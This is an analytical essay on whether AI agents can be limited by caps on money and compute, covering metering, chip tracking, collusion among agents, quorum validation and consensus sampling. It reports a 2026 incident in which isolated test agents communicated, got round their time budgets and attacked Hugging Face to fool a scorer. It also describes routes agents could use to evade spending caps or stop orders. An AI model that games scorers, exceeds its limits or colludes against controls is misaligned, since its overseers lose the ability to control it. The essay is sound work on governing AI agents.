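A payment limit is enforced outside the agent's software. If an owner gives an agent a card with a limit of $100 a day, the bank declines any payment that would exceed it, whatever the agent does. Blockchain wallets can have similar rules. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) reports that most agents that trade on blockchains have preset spending limits and lists of approved actions. These checks have to happen before a blockchain payment because nobody can reverse it afterwards.

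A limit on spending does not limit how much an agent can hold. An agent that can spend $100 a day could still earn and keep $10 million. At that rate the money would take 274 years to spend, so it would be of little use to the agent while the limit lasted, but removing the limit would make the whole sum available at once.

Cryptocurrency makes spending limits easier to avoid. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that authorities cannot freeze an account if the agent holds the keys. Authorities can intervene mainly at companies that keep customers' keys and at the points where people exchange cryptocurrency for goods or ordinary money. An agent could avoid these controls by using a poorly supervised exchange, paying in stablecoins (tokens whose value follows an ordinary currency), or mixing its coins with other people's to hide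 where they came from.

Marino and Juels overstate the difficulty in the case of stablecoins. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, can freeze tokens at an address, and Wu reports that agents on blockchains pay mainly in stablecoins, especially USDC. A cap would be harder to apply to savings. In an experiment Wu describes, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes bitcoin, had 36 language models make monetary decisions in 9,000 scenarios. For payments, 53 percent of the answers favored stablecoins, but for long-term savings, 79 percent favored bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it.

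### Cloud providers

Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, because they charge for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rates these records as ready to use. Their main weakness is that each provider's records cover only its own chips. If five providers each allow a customer 1,000 chips, the customer can rent 5,000.

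Expressing the limit as a share of each provider's capacity would remove the need for providers to compare records. If no provider lets a customer use more than 10 percent of that provider's capacity, no customer can exceed 10 percent of all the providers' capacity combined. Each provider would still need to identify its customers well enough to stop them from registering twice. The rule would also be very disruptive for a large AI company that rents most of one provider's machines.

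A cap set as a share of a network's total is only meaningful if the total is accurate, which is doubtful on networks that rent out strangers' computers. The network io.net lists 327,000 devices, but Wu reports that only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. The list includes old registrations and fake devices from an attack in 2024. A 1 percent cap based on the listed total would allow 3,270 devices, which could be from about half of the active machines to all of them.

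Providers can also try to infer what customers are doing without reading their data. Ansari cites a test in which software recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. However, nobody had systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. The test also involved recognizing training, whereas agents mostly use inference, which means running a finished model. A provider can count the hours a customer's chips spend on inference, but can't tell from that count whether the chips are serving one agent or a thousand.

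### Meters on chips

A meter on the chip would cover private data centers as well as clouds. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes how such a meter could enforce an agent's budget. An authority signs a licence for a fixed amount of computation. The chip counts down as it works and stops at zero, without needing an internet connection. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, so a licence for 10^20 operations would last a little over a day. The chip could certify which model ran and how much computation it used, but not whether the result was harmful. Whoever holds the signing key would have power over every agent that needs a licence.

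Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are a more ambitious version, in which a second processor would monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip, and a sealed case would disable the device if anyone tampered with it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the oversight that rival countries would need in order to trust such chips, including a design they can all inspect, observers in the factories, a registry of chips, and tests on random samples. If inspectors test one device in a thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

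By the same calculation, the chance of catching a batch of ten chips is only 1 percent. That matters little for training a leading model, which takes thousands of chips, but an agent can run on a handful. The other safeguards might detect a small batch, though Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious users could probably still get small amounts of unregistered compute.

In April 2026, Ansari listed on-chip metering among the techniques that still lack a working prototype. Existing chips count their own operations, but the counters are meant for debugging, and owners can access them through the chip's basic software. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and wide deployment another four years. On that estimate, widespread use would come in 2032 at the earliest, even if chip companies started now.

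By late 2026, companies have built a way to check where chips are. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of its products. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require security checks on exported chips more generally. One possible check is to time a chip's reply to a server. A chip that replies within ten milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light.

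The chip industry's trade association has called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member of the association, told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, finds that location checks would be affordable and produce leads on smugglers but have significant shortcomings. The bill also allows periodic inspections instead of signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first. In early December, Congress was still considering the bill as part of the annual defense act. Even a perfect tracking system would show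 only where a chip is, not what it is computing or for which agent.

### Why inference is hard to cap

Measuring resource use also requires a rule about what to add up. Existing legal thresholds for AI compute mostly count the total used to train one model. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) explains why a similar limit on inference would work poorly. Suppose a rule allows ten million tokens per run. An agent could use them all to write half a plan, save it, and finish it in a second run. Another agent might later find the plan in a database and use it for a few thousand tokens, without knowing how much computation produced it. And if an agent keeps training its model on its own best results, there is no clear line between training and inference.

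Agents can also work on the same problem in parallel, even if their owners don't know of one another. Suppose one randomized search has a 1 percent chance of finding a dangerous shortcut. With 100 independent searches, the chance that at least one finds it is 63 percent, and with 300 it is 95 percent, even though each search stays within its own limit.

Adding up everything a controller uses in a month would remove the need to define a run, but it would not account for saved results or searches by agents with different controllers. Choosing the limit would also be hard, because researchers know much less about how capability grows with inference than with training, and the relationship varies with the task and the model. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row on its own. Actions are easier to count than computation, but this limit has a similar weakness, since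 a second agent could continue where the first stopped.

### Private hardware and hired help

Some agents run outside these meters, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, without a model provider counting tokens or a cloud company sending a bill. Wu describes one such model, Covenant-72B, which more than 70 independent operators trained together in early 2026. At four bits each, its 72 billion parameters take up 36 gigabytes, which fits on two gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. Aarne and Petrie think their scheme could probably exempt consumer cards.

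Larger open-weight models are harder to hide. Four of the agents in the *Agents of Chaos* study used Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters and needs a server with several data-center chips. A cap on large shares of compute could ignore a few private servers like this, since they bring nobody close to a tenth of the world's total. But they matter a great deal if the cap is meant to ensure that no dangerous agent runs unsupervised.

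An agent can also get resources through people. Marino and Juels note that agents could use cryptocurrency to buy goods and services and hire help. If an agent pays a freelancer $5,000 to rent a server, the cloud provider has a human customer with valid identification. The agent's bank would record the payment but not its purpose, and a cryptocurrency payment would leave no bank record. This works best for small amounts. An agent that wanted a large share of the world's cloud capacity would need people to buy billions of dollars' worth of computing for it, which would be hard to do without attracting attention.

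### Whether a cap only moves the advantage

Even if all the meters worked, capping one resource might only move the advantage to another. In a society of equally intelligent agents, none of which intends harm, one agent could get slightly ahead and use its lead to gain more compute, which would put it further ahead. If the others then capped compute, the leader could turn to better data, more efficient algorithms, control of the physical machines or, most dangerously, influence over whoever writes the rules. Making unused compute credits expire would not help, because the leader would store its advantage in something that lasts. If this is right, a society needs a separate limit on every way a temporary lead can become lasting power.

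US controls on chip exports are a real-world test of this argument. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security therefore extended the controls to remote access, which it said should stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Smuggling is another way around the controls, and CSET calls it "indisputable" that chips are reaching unauthorized countries, including China.

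In both cases, companies obtained the same resource in a different way. This supports the narrower claim that a cap on compute has to cover chips that people buy, rent or smuggle. US regulators took four years to extend the controls from buying to renting.

The broader claim depends on how easily one resource can replace another. As a toy example, suppose an agent's power is the square root of the product of its compute and its data. A cap that cuts its compute to a quarter halves its power, unless it can get four times as much data. The cap achieves a lot if good data is scarce, but little if the agent can easily get more. In this model, an agent with no compute has no power, however much data it has. The argument therefore shows that a cap on one resource is incomplete but can still be useful. Its strongest point concerns influence over the rules, which none of the four meters measures.

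### When agents run the meters

AI agents increasingly help run computing infrastructure, including the systems that schedule work, check identities and respond to attacks. A cap on compute would depend on these systems, so the agents it is meant to limit could end up enforcing it.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, model five such agents after a government lawfully orders a program to stop. From the normal starting state, no agent can defeat the order alone, but some groups of agents can, even though each agent acts within its permissions and none has to intend the result. A reviewer who checked the agents one at a time could miss the danger. Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand for one imagined system and ran no experiments, so their result is a reason to check real systems but not evidence that those systems have the flaw.

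They recommend keeping at least one way, which the agents cannot alter, to observe and stop the machines. A stop should also apply to any copy or successor of the program and hold even when part of the control system fails. But a stop this strict can block legitimate restarts.

### Legal limits in late 2026

No law in force appears to cap what AI agents may hold. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but it does not forbid such models. A 2023 US order required developers to report very large training runs, until the government revoked it in January 2025. Older limits on human holdings, such as those on commodity futures, presumably cover what an agent buys for its owner, but they were not written with agents in mind.

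The closest thing to a cap on compute is the US rule on remote access to chips, in force since November 19, 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing to companies from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100 chips.

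This resembles a per-controller cap in some ways. The rule is based on the location of a company's ultimate parent, even when a subsidiary is located elsewhere, and it counts data centers that share their work as one system. But it counts other data centers individually, and the government can license larger amounts. It also depends on where a company is based rather than what its agents do, so an American company could run any number of agents on any number of chips without reaching the threshold.

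## Whether separately capped agents act separately

Even with perfect registries and meters, a cap on each controller is useful only if the controllers do not fail together or collude.

### Effective share

The important figure is therefore the effective share, the combined share of all the holders that would act together. Suppose ten firms each hold 10 percent of a market's compute, the most a cap allows, and four of them run their agents on the same model. An attacker who finds a message that makes this model obey strangers gains control of 40 percent of the compute, enough to block a quorum system.

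The effective share depends on the cause of the failure. If seven of the ten firms rent their computers from one cloud company, an outage there stops 70 percent of the market, including agents that run on different models. A regulator would therefore have to estimate a separate share for each common cause of failure, instead of sorting the firms into fixed groups and adding up each group's holdings. It could do this only for the causes it foresaw.

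An extra rule could cap each model's share of the market. In the example, a 10 percent cap would force the ten firms to use ten different models. But different developers train their models on much of the same text, and some also train them on the output of other models, so all ten might still share a flaw.

No public count of agents by model family appears to exist, and the nearest substitute is spending. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated in December 2025 that 40 percent of what companies spent on language models went to Anthropic, 27 percent to OpenAI and 21 percent to Google. If agents followed the same pattern, a flaw common to Anthropic's models would affect more than a third of all agents. But the estimate is a year old, Menlo invests in Anthropic, and the same money can pay for one large agent or many small ones. Models in the same family may also have different flaws.

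### Honest validators that make the same mistake

Some systems ask AI models to vote on whether an action is acceptable. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes AI validators voting on a request to let an account change a live system that it could previously only read. Every validator is "honest" in the sense that it follows the voting protocol, and enough of them approve the request. But the change breaks a rule that keeps parts of the system separate, which all the approving validators missed. The usual proofs allow for some number *f* of Byzantine validators and assume that all the others apply the system's rules correctly.

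He and Yu drop this assumption and add two numbers to the fault bound. The first, *e*, is the largest number of honest validators that would approve the same invalid request. The second, *u*, is the largest number that would fail to support a valid request, because they reject it, abstain or answer too late. Both are statistical limits that hold with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. If there are *N* validators and a request needs *q* votes, the system must meet three conditions:

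- *q* > *f* + *e*, so that Byzantine and mistaken validators together cannot approve an invalid request.
- 2*q* − *N* > *f*, so that two conflicting requests cannot both pass.
- *q* ≤ *N* − *f* − *u*, so that a valid request can pass without any Byzantine votes.

The condition on conflicting requests is the old rule about overlapping quorums. It does not include *e*, because a mistaken validator still votes only once.

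Suppose that 10 of 100 validators are Byzantine and another 40 run the same model. The overlap rule requires at least 56 votes. If the model wrongly approves a request, the request gets at most 50 votes and fails. But if the model wrongly rejects valid requests, only 50 dependable votes remain, so the Byzantine validators can block those requests. No *q* that satisfies the overlap rule prevents this. A system at the classical limit, with 33 Byzantine validators out of 100, cannot tolerate even one honest validator that rejects a valid request.

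Adding more validators that are copies of the same model does not help. Suppose that each of seven validators wrongly approves a certain kind of invalid request 10 percent of the time, and that five votes are enough for approval. If their errors are independent, such a request passes about once in 5,700 attempts. If all seven are copies that make the same mistakes, it passes once in ten attempts, and the rate would be the same with 700 copies.

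Validators with different names or developers may not be independent either. In a 1986 experiment that He and Yu cite, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent errors would explain.

The three conditions follow easily from the definitions. Measuring *e* is harder, and He and Yu report no measurements of it. They warn that a few hundred test cases cannot establish a failure rate of one in a million, and that an attacker can choose requests unlike the test cases. They suggest that test results should typically expire after 30 days, or as soon as a model changes. They also prove that counting votes cannot guarantee a valid decision without some outside check or a known limit on how many validators make the same mistake. A cap on holdings can keep *f*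 low but does not affect *e*.

### Ethereum's client software

Separately owned Ethereum validators can fail together because many run the same software. Validators can choose among several programs, called clients, that different teams wrote to the same specification. According to *Client diversity* (2025), a page on the project's website, Lighthouse had 42.7 percent of the network in October 2025, Prysm 30.9 percent and Teku 13.9 percent. A bug in either Lighthouse or Prysm could therefore affect more than 30 percent of validators at once, whoever owned them.

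On December 4, 2025, nearly all Prysm nodes became overloaded because certain votes from other nodes made them repeat demanding calculations. Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems*, a set of reports by Prysm's developer, says that participation in voting fell as low as 75 percent. Over about four and a half hours, 248 of 1,344 blocks were missing. Users noticed little, because more than two thirds of the stake was still voting and blocks continued to become final. If Prysm had run more than a third of the network, blocks would have stopped becoming final for a while. A bug in a client that ran more than two thirds of the network could have made an invalid chain final.

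A similar bug in Lighthouse would have been more dangerous. Offchain Labs cited an estimate that Lighthouse may have had more than 56 percent of the network on December 12. *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* gives lower figures for validators that used one particular service for buying and selling blocks. Those that ran only Lighthouse had 39 percent of the turns to propose a block, or 45 percent excluding turns that the service could not observe. On any of these figures, the bug would have stopped finality.

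Different clients can also fail together. In May 2023, Ethereum stopped finalizing blocks twice, for about 25 minutes and then for about an hour, and participation fell as low as 30.7 percent. Prysm had only a third of the network, so it could not have caused this alone. Prysm and Teku both became overloaded when they received many valid but outdated votes. Lighthouse ignored those votes and kept working. Offchain Labs notes that ignoring them would have made things worse if the network had really split into rival chains. This is a good argument for running a variety of clients, since nobody could have known in advance which design would cope better.

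The closest real case to an honest quorum occurred on Holesky, an Ethereum test network. Each validator also needs a second program to process transactions. Sigma Prime's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* reports that three of these programs, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the same wrong setting after an upgrade on February 24, 2025. All three accepted an invalid block, and because most validators used one of them, a supermajority voted for it. Developers corrected the setting quickly, but the network took about two weeks to finalize blocks again. Counting the three programs as independent would have badly underestimated the effective share.

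### The July 2026 agent incident

Shared software makes validators fail by accident. Agents that run on the same model can also cooperate deliberately, even if their developer tries to keep them apart. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended each to work alone. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

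Many of these agents could not complete their tasks in the required way, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. In their written reasoning, agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help other agents. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had included some cooperation with other agents, which could explain their willingness to help, but METR did not investigate this possibility.

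Each agent had a separate limit on how long it could work, but the group found ways around these limits. The agent that set up the main message board passed its research to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget left. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Other agents looked for those whose budgets had nearly run out and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the rest of the group useful information. METR believes the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone.

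Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it. Most agents in the test never used the board, so this figure is not the chance that any given agent would join. The high rate does suggest that isolation was the main safeguard, and that little held the agents back once it failed. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. A more varied group might have cooperated less, but the incident provides no such group for comparison.

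All these agents belonged to OpenAI, so a per-controller cap would have counted them together. It would not count similar agents with different owners together, even if they found a way to communicate. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the transcripts and warns that their analysis was often unreliable, so the details of who did what are less certain than the overall scale.

### Collusion between pricing agents

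Agents can also collude without exchanging messages. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents sell competing products and set new prices in every period. Most of the agents used DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. Each agent saw its own prices, sales and profits but did not know how customers would respond to a price. The researchers told "patient" agents to maximize profit over the long term and "myopic" agents to maximize it over the short term. They also varied how much of their competitors' price history the agents could see. They compared the final prices with the competitive level, which is what rational sellers would charge if they competed only once.

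| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 myopic agents | About 0% |
| 2 patient agents | 22% |
| 1 patient and 1 myopic agent | 10% |
| 2 agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| 1 patient agent and 1 simple trial-and-error algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| 1 larger and 1 smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| 3 patient agents | 36% |
| 4 patient agents | 11% |
| 5 patient agents | 3% |

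These results give some support to caps. A limit of 20 percent of the market per seller guarantees at least five sellers, and five agents failed to sustain high prices in the time the experiment allowed. A limit of 34 percent allows as few as three sellers, and prices rose most with three agents. However, the five agents might have learned to collude with more time, since adding sellers also slowed collusion.

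Using different models seems to be weak protection against collusion. When a model with 32 billion parameters competed against one with 14 billion, the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) likewise finds that mixing models does not change the average level of collusion, although it changes which agent sets the price and which one profits. It also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Differences in goals, information or learning method did more to prevent collusion than differences between language models.

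The evidence is mixed on whether telling agents not to collude works. Keppo and colleagues found that such instructions affected GPT-5-mini, a commercial model. In an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but a mechanism that enforced the rule did.

All these agents were trying to make a profit, and sellers can easily do that without an agreement by charging high prices. Trying to take over a market's infrastructure would probably require much closer coordination, so these experiments provide little evidence about how likely such an attempt is.

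### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

Some researchers think designers can prevent collusion even among AI systems far more capable than people. Eric Drexler argues this in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay adapted from part of his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He would divide a large task among separate systems. Some would compete to propose plans, and others would look for faults in them. People would then choose a plan with AI advice, and specialized agents would carry out its steps while other systems checked their work.

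Drexler argues that collusion is easiest when the participants are few and similar, communicate freely, meet repeatedly, and can observe what the others do. It is also easier if it can succeed without everyone's help. Designers can reverse all of these conditions by using many systems with different training and opposed goals, restricting communication, and giving each system a single decision to make with no memory of earlier ones. They can also arrange the work so that one critic can expose a bad plan. Much of this is good engineering anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics improve the results.

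A design like this may need only one honest critic among ten if people can check that critic's objection for themselves, whereas a quorum system needs more than two thirds of its members to be honest. But the critics must not all miss the same problems. Someone also has to check the objections, or one faulty critic could hold up every good plan.

The evidence fits this argument fairly well. There were many OpenAI agents, but most were copies of one model, they could exchange messages for days, and they did not need every agent to take part. In the pricing experiments, five sellers colluded less than two did, and unequal access to information also reduced collusion. The main exception is that using different language models in those experiments made little difference. But those models all had the same goal, and Drexler would give them opposed goals.

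Drexler's proposal is mainly about systems that answer questions, and it assumes that designers control what information each system receives. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: deployments governed by one organisation, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation could create Drexler's conditions among its own agents. Caps would be needed most in open environments, where nobody can decide which models other people use or whom their agents talk to.

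### Consensus sampling

A more formal approach combines several models' answers so that a few unsafe models cannot determine the result. In the fault-tolerant design by deVadoss and Artzt, several models vote on each action. Voting is hard to apply to written answers because two good answers rarely use the same words. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) instead compares how likely each model is to give a particular answer.

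The algorithm uses *k* models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, without needing to know which ones. It picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and accepts the answer with probability

(average of the *s* lowest probabilities that any models give the answer) / (average of all *k* probabilities).

If it rejects the answer, it tries again, up to *R* times in all. After that it abstains.

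In an example with five models and *s* = 3, two models are compromised and give a harmful answer half the time, while the other three never give it. The three lowest probabilities of that answer are all zero, so the algorithm never accepts it. If a third model has the same flaw, the three lowest probabilities are 0, 0 and 0.5, which average 0.167. The average of all five is 0.3, so the algorithm accepts the harmful answer 0.167/0.3, or 56 percent, of the times it comes up.

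The guarantee follows from the formula because the chance of drawing an answer in any round is the average of all *k* probabilities, which cancels the denominator. The chance that a round both draws and accepts the answer is therefore the average of the *s* lowest probabilities, which is at most the average for the safest *s* models. Over all rounds, the risk of a harmful answer is at most *R* times the average risk of those *s* models, whatever the other models do. If that average is one in a million and *R* is 10, the risk is at most one in 100,000.

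The drawback is that the algorithm sometimes abstains from answering. If each round has a 20 percent chance of producing an accepted answer, the algorithm abstains after ten rounds 11 percent of the time. If the models have less in common and the chance is 2 percent, it abstains 82 percent of the time. Allowing more rounds reduces abstentions but raises the limit on risk in proportion. A lower *s* makes the output safer but causes more abstentions. If *s* equals *k*, the algorithm never abstains, but it only returns the answer of a randomly chosen model.

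*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a way to abstain less often. In one version, when the original algorithm would abstain, the new one does so with probability one half and otherwise returns one of the answers that came closest to acceptance. The simple limit on risk does not cover these extra answers, so their safety needs a separate argument.

Both algorithms require the probability that each model gives to every candidate answer, which commercial services often do not reveal. They also work only where one operator can hold back an answer until it has queried all the models. A bank could do this before approving an agent's large payment, but not for payments that agents make elsewhere.

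## Whether a share of resources measures power

In a consensus protocol, a share of the votes measures power because the software determines what that share can do. An attacker with 30 percent of the votes on a bank's ledger cannot stop an entry from becoming final, because every honest computer accepts an entry once it has two thirds of the votes, and the other 70 percent are enough. No such rule determines what an agent can do with a given share of compute or money in an economy or a war. A threshold on those resources would need some other mechanism that connects what an agent holds to what it can do.

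### Companies and markets

Under British company law, changing a company's constitution takes 75 percent of the votes cast, so anyone with more than a quarter can block a change. A rule that no controller may hold more than 20 percent of the votes would therefore give a guarantee much like the one on a ledger. The rule would have to apply to votes rather than money, because the two can differ widely. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of the votes at Meta with less than 15 percent of its shares.

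The market share that gives a company power over prices depends on demand. Suppose the power stations in a region can supply 100 gigawatts, and customers need 97 on a hot afternoon. A company with only 5 gigawatts can cause a blackout by switching off, so it can charge almost any price. On a mild day, when customers need 70, even a company with 25 gigawatts cannot do this. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission therefore tests both whether a seller has at least 20 percent of the market and whether customers could manage without that seller at peak demand. An agent with 5 percent of the world's cloud capacity would pass the first test but fail the second if customers needed more than 95 percent of that capacity at peak demand.

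### Armed conflict

In 1916, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of battle in which each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. A side's fighting strength is therefore proportional to the square of its numbers. If 30 units meet 70 equally good ones, the larger side wins with √(70² − 30²), or about 63, left. But if the 70 are divided into seven groups of 10 that fight one after another, the 30 win every battle and finish with √(30² − 7 × 10²), or about 14.

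The model does give a threshold, but the threshold depends on how divided everyone else is. An attacker with a share *s* can defeat *n* equal opponents one at a time if

*s* > 1/(1 + √*n*).

This threshold is one half against a single opponent, one third against four, and 10 percent against 81. In this model, a 10 percent cap would fail if the other 90 percent were split equally among more than 81 holders who never helped one another.

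Divided opponents often lose to smaller forces, although real wars rarely follow Lanchester's equations. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* cites the Spanish conquistadors, who exploited conflicts among the peoples of the Americas, and the Persian Empire, which sponsored wars between Greek cities. Dispersing resources is therefore enough only if small holders can combine against an attacker and the attackers among them cannot combine against everyone else. Consensus software coordinates honest nodes by giving them all the same rules to follow. In an open economy, the channels that let agents organize a defence would also let them collude.

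### Harms that need few resources

The broadest argument for caps is that even a malevolent AI is harmless as long as it has little power. This is true by definition if "power" means the ability to do harm, but a cap limits resources, and some kinds of harm require very few.

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread to thousands of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. In 2021 criminals used one stolen password to break into the systems of Colonial Pipeline, which then shut down a pipeline that carried nearly half the fuel for the US East Coast. Canadian researchers reported in 2018 that they had assembled horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. None of these people needed a significant share of any resource, because the program and the virus could copy themselves and the password gave the criminals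 access to far more than they owned.

AI may put more such harms within reach of small holders, whom a cap on large holdings would not affect. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* series that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Frontier performance takes a little longer to reach models that run on a consumer graphics card, a year or less on several measures of general ability, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

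There is little sign of widespread damage so far. Polls in June and September 2026 detected no increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident after the release of Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models. The polls could have missed a small increase, and they provide almost no evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. Defences also sometimes hold. In October, AI agents in another organisation's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff but, according to Epoch's *Our latest work*, they did not access any private data.

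Dispersing resources can raise the risk of disaster. If one holder has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, 50 independent holders with the same chance have a 39 percent chance of causing at least one. Dispersal is still worthwhile if each of the 50 could do only a small part of the damage that one large holder could, but not if any of them could cause the worst possible disaster, for example by releasing a contagious virus.

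A limit on the AI system itself would also apply to holders with a small share of resources. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes measuring how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues a goal. The method would train simple classifiers to detect these traits from the model's internal activity, then adjust that activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and does not test it. Anyone with a downloaded model could also run it without these controls.

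### What a fixed budget buys

A cap that keeps an agent harmless today may not do so next year, because the same budget will buy more. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents. An agent with $300 could have paid for 1,000 such answers at first and 750,000 by the end.

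If costs fell at the average rate, a regulator would have to cut a $10,000 limit to about $770 after one year and $59 after two to keep an agent's abilities constant. But no single schedule would fit every task, because the rate varies. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. The decline was also fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at a rate equal to 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

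A limit on the number of computer operations would loosen more slowly than a limit on money, because cheaper chips and price competition would not affect it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year overall, and about threefold from better algorithms alone. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, a fixed number of operations would do 27 times as much after three years. These estimates rely on benchmarks, and the full cost of finishing real work, including failed attempts and human checks, has probably fallen less.

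Aarne and Petrie see the same weakness in agreements between countries that would limit the size of AI models or the computation that goes into them. A country with more computers than it needs to build the permitted models could use the spare ones to run AI research assistants, whose discoveries would help it build more capable models within the limit. Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries could also cap the total computing power in their data centers, which would slow this process.

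If what matters is an agent's strength relative to others, a cap on its share of resources still works when algorithms improve equally for everyone. An agent with 5 percent of the world's compute still has 5 percent of what the world's compute can do. Others can do more with the remaining 95 percent too, and can use it for defence.

A holder's share of compute measures its power only if improvements in algorithms spread to other holders. A holder at a 10 percent cap whose algorithms are 4.5 times as efficient as everyone else's has 45 units of useful compute against their 90, or one third of the total. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a lead of about 16 months is enough to produce that advantage.

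Second, the harm must not require a fixed amount of capability. Epoch AI reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. With threefold progress in algorithms, useful compute grows almost eightfold a year. If both rates continued, an attack that now takes 10 percent of the world's compute would take 1.3 percent in a year and 0.16 percent in two, unless defences also improved. A holder could become able to carry out the attack while staying far below its cap.

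### Who has the compute

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates this as equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, most of it in chips Google designed itself. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or computers they rented abroad. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips were smuggled into China through Malaysia, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could account for the millions of chips needed to close most of the gap.

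No single owner would therefore exceed a one-third cap yet, but two owners together would. The four companies other than Google held about 46 percent in total, so the largest of the four held at least 11.5 percent, and that company and Google together held more than 36 percent.

OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in these figures because they rent nearly all their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the leading developers used, whoever owned it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. If Google's 5 million are a quarter of the world total, that total was about 20 million, and these five developers used roughly 31 percent of it.

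| Where the cap applies | Largest holder, end of 2025 | Share | Within a one-third cap? | Within a 10 percent cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's home country | United States | At least 71% | No | No |
| Owner | Google | About 25% | Yes | No |
| Developer using the chips | OpenAI | About 9% | Yes | Probably |

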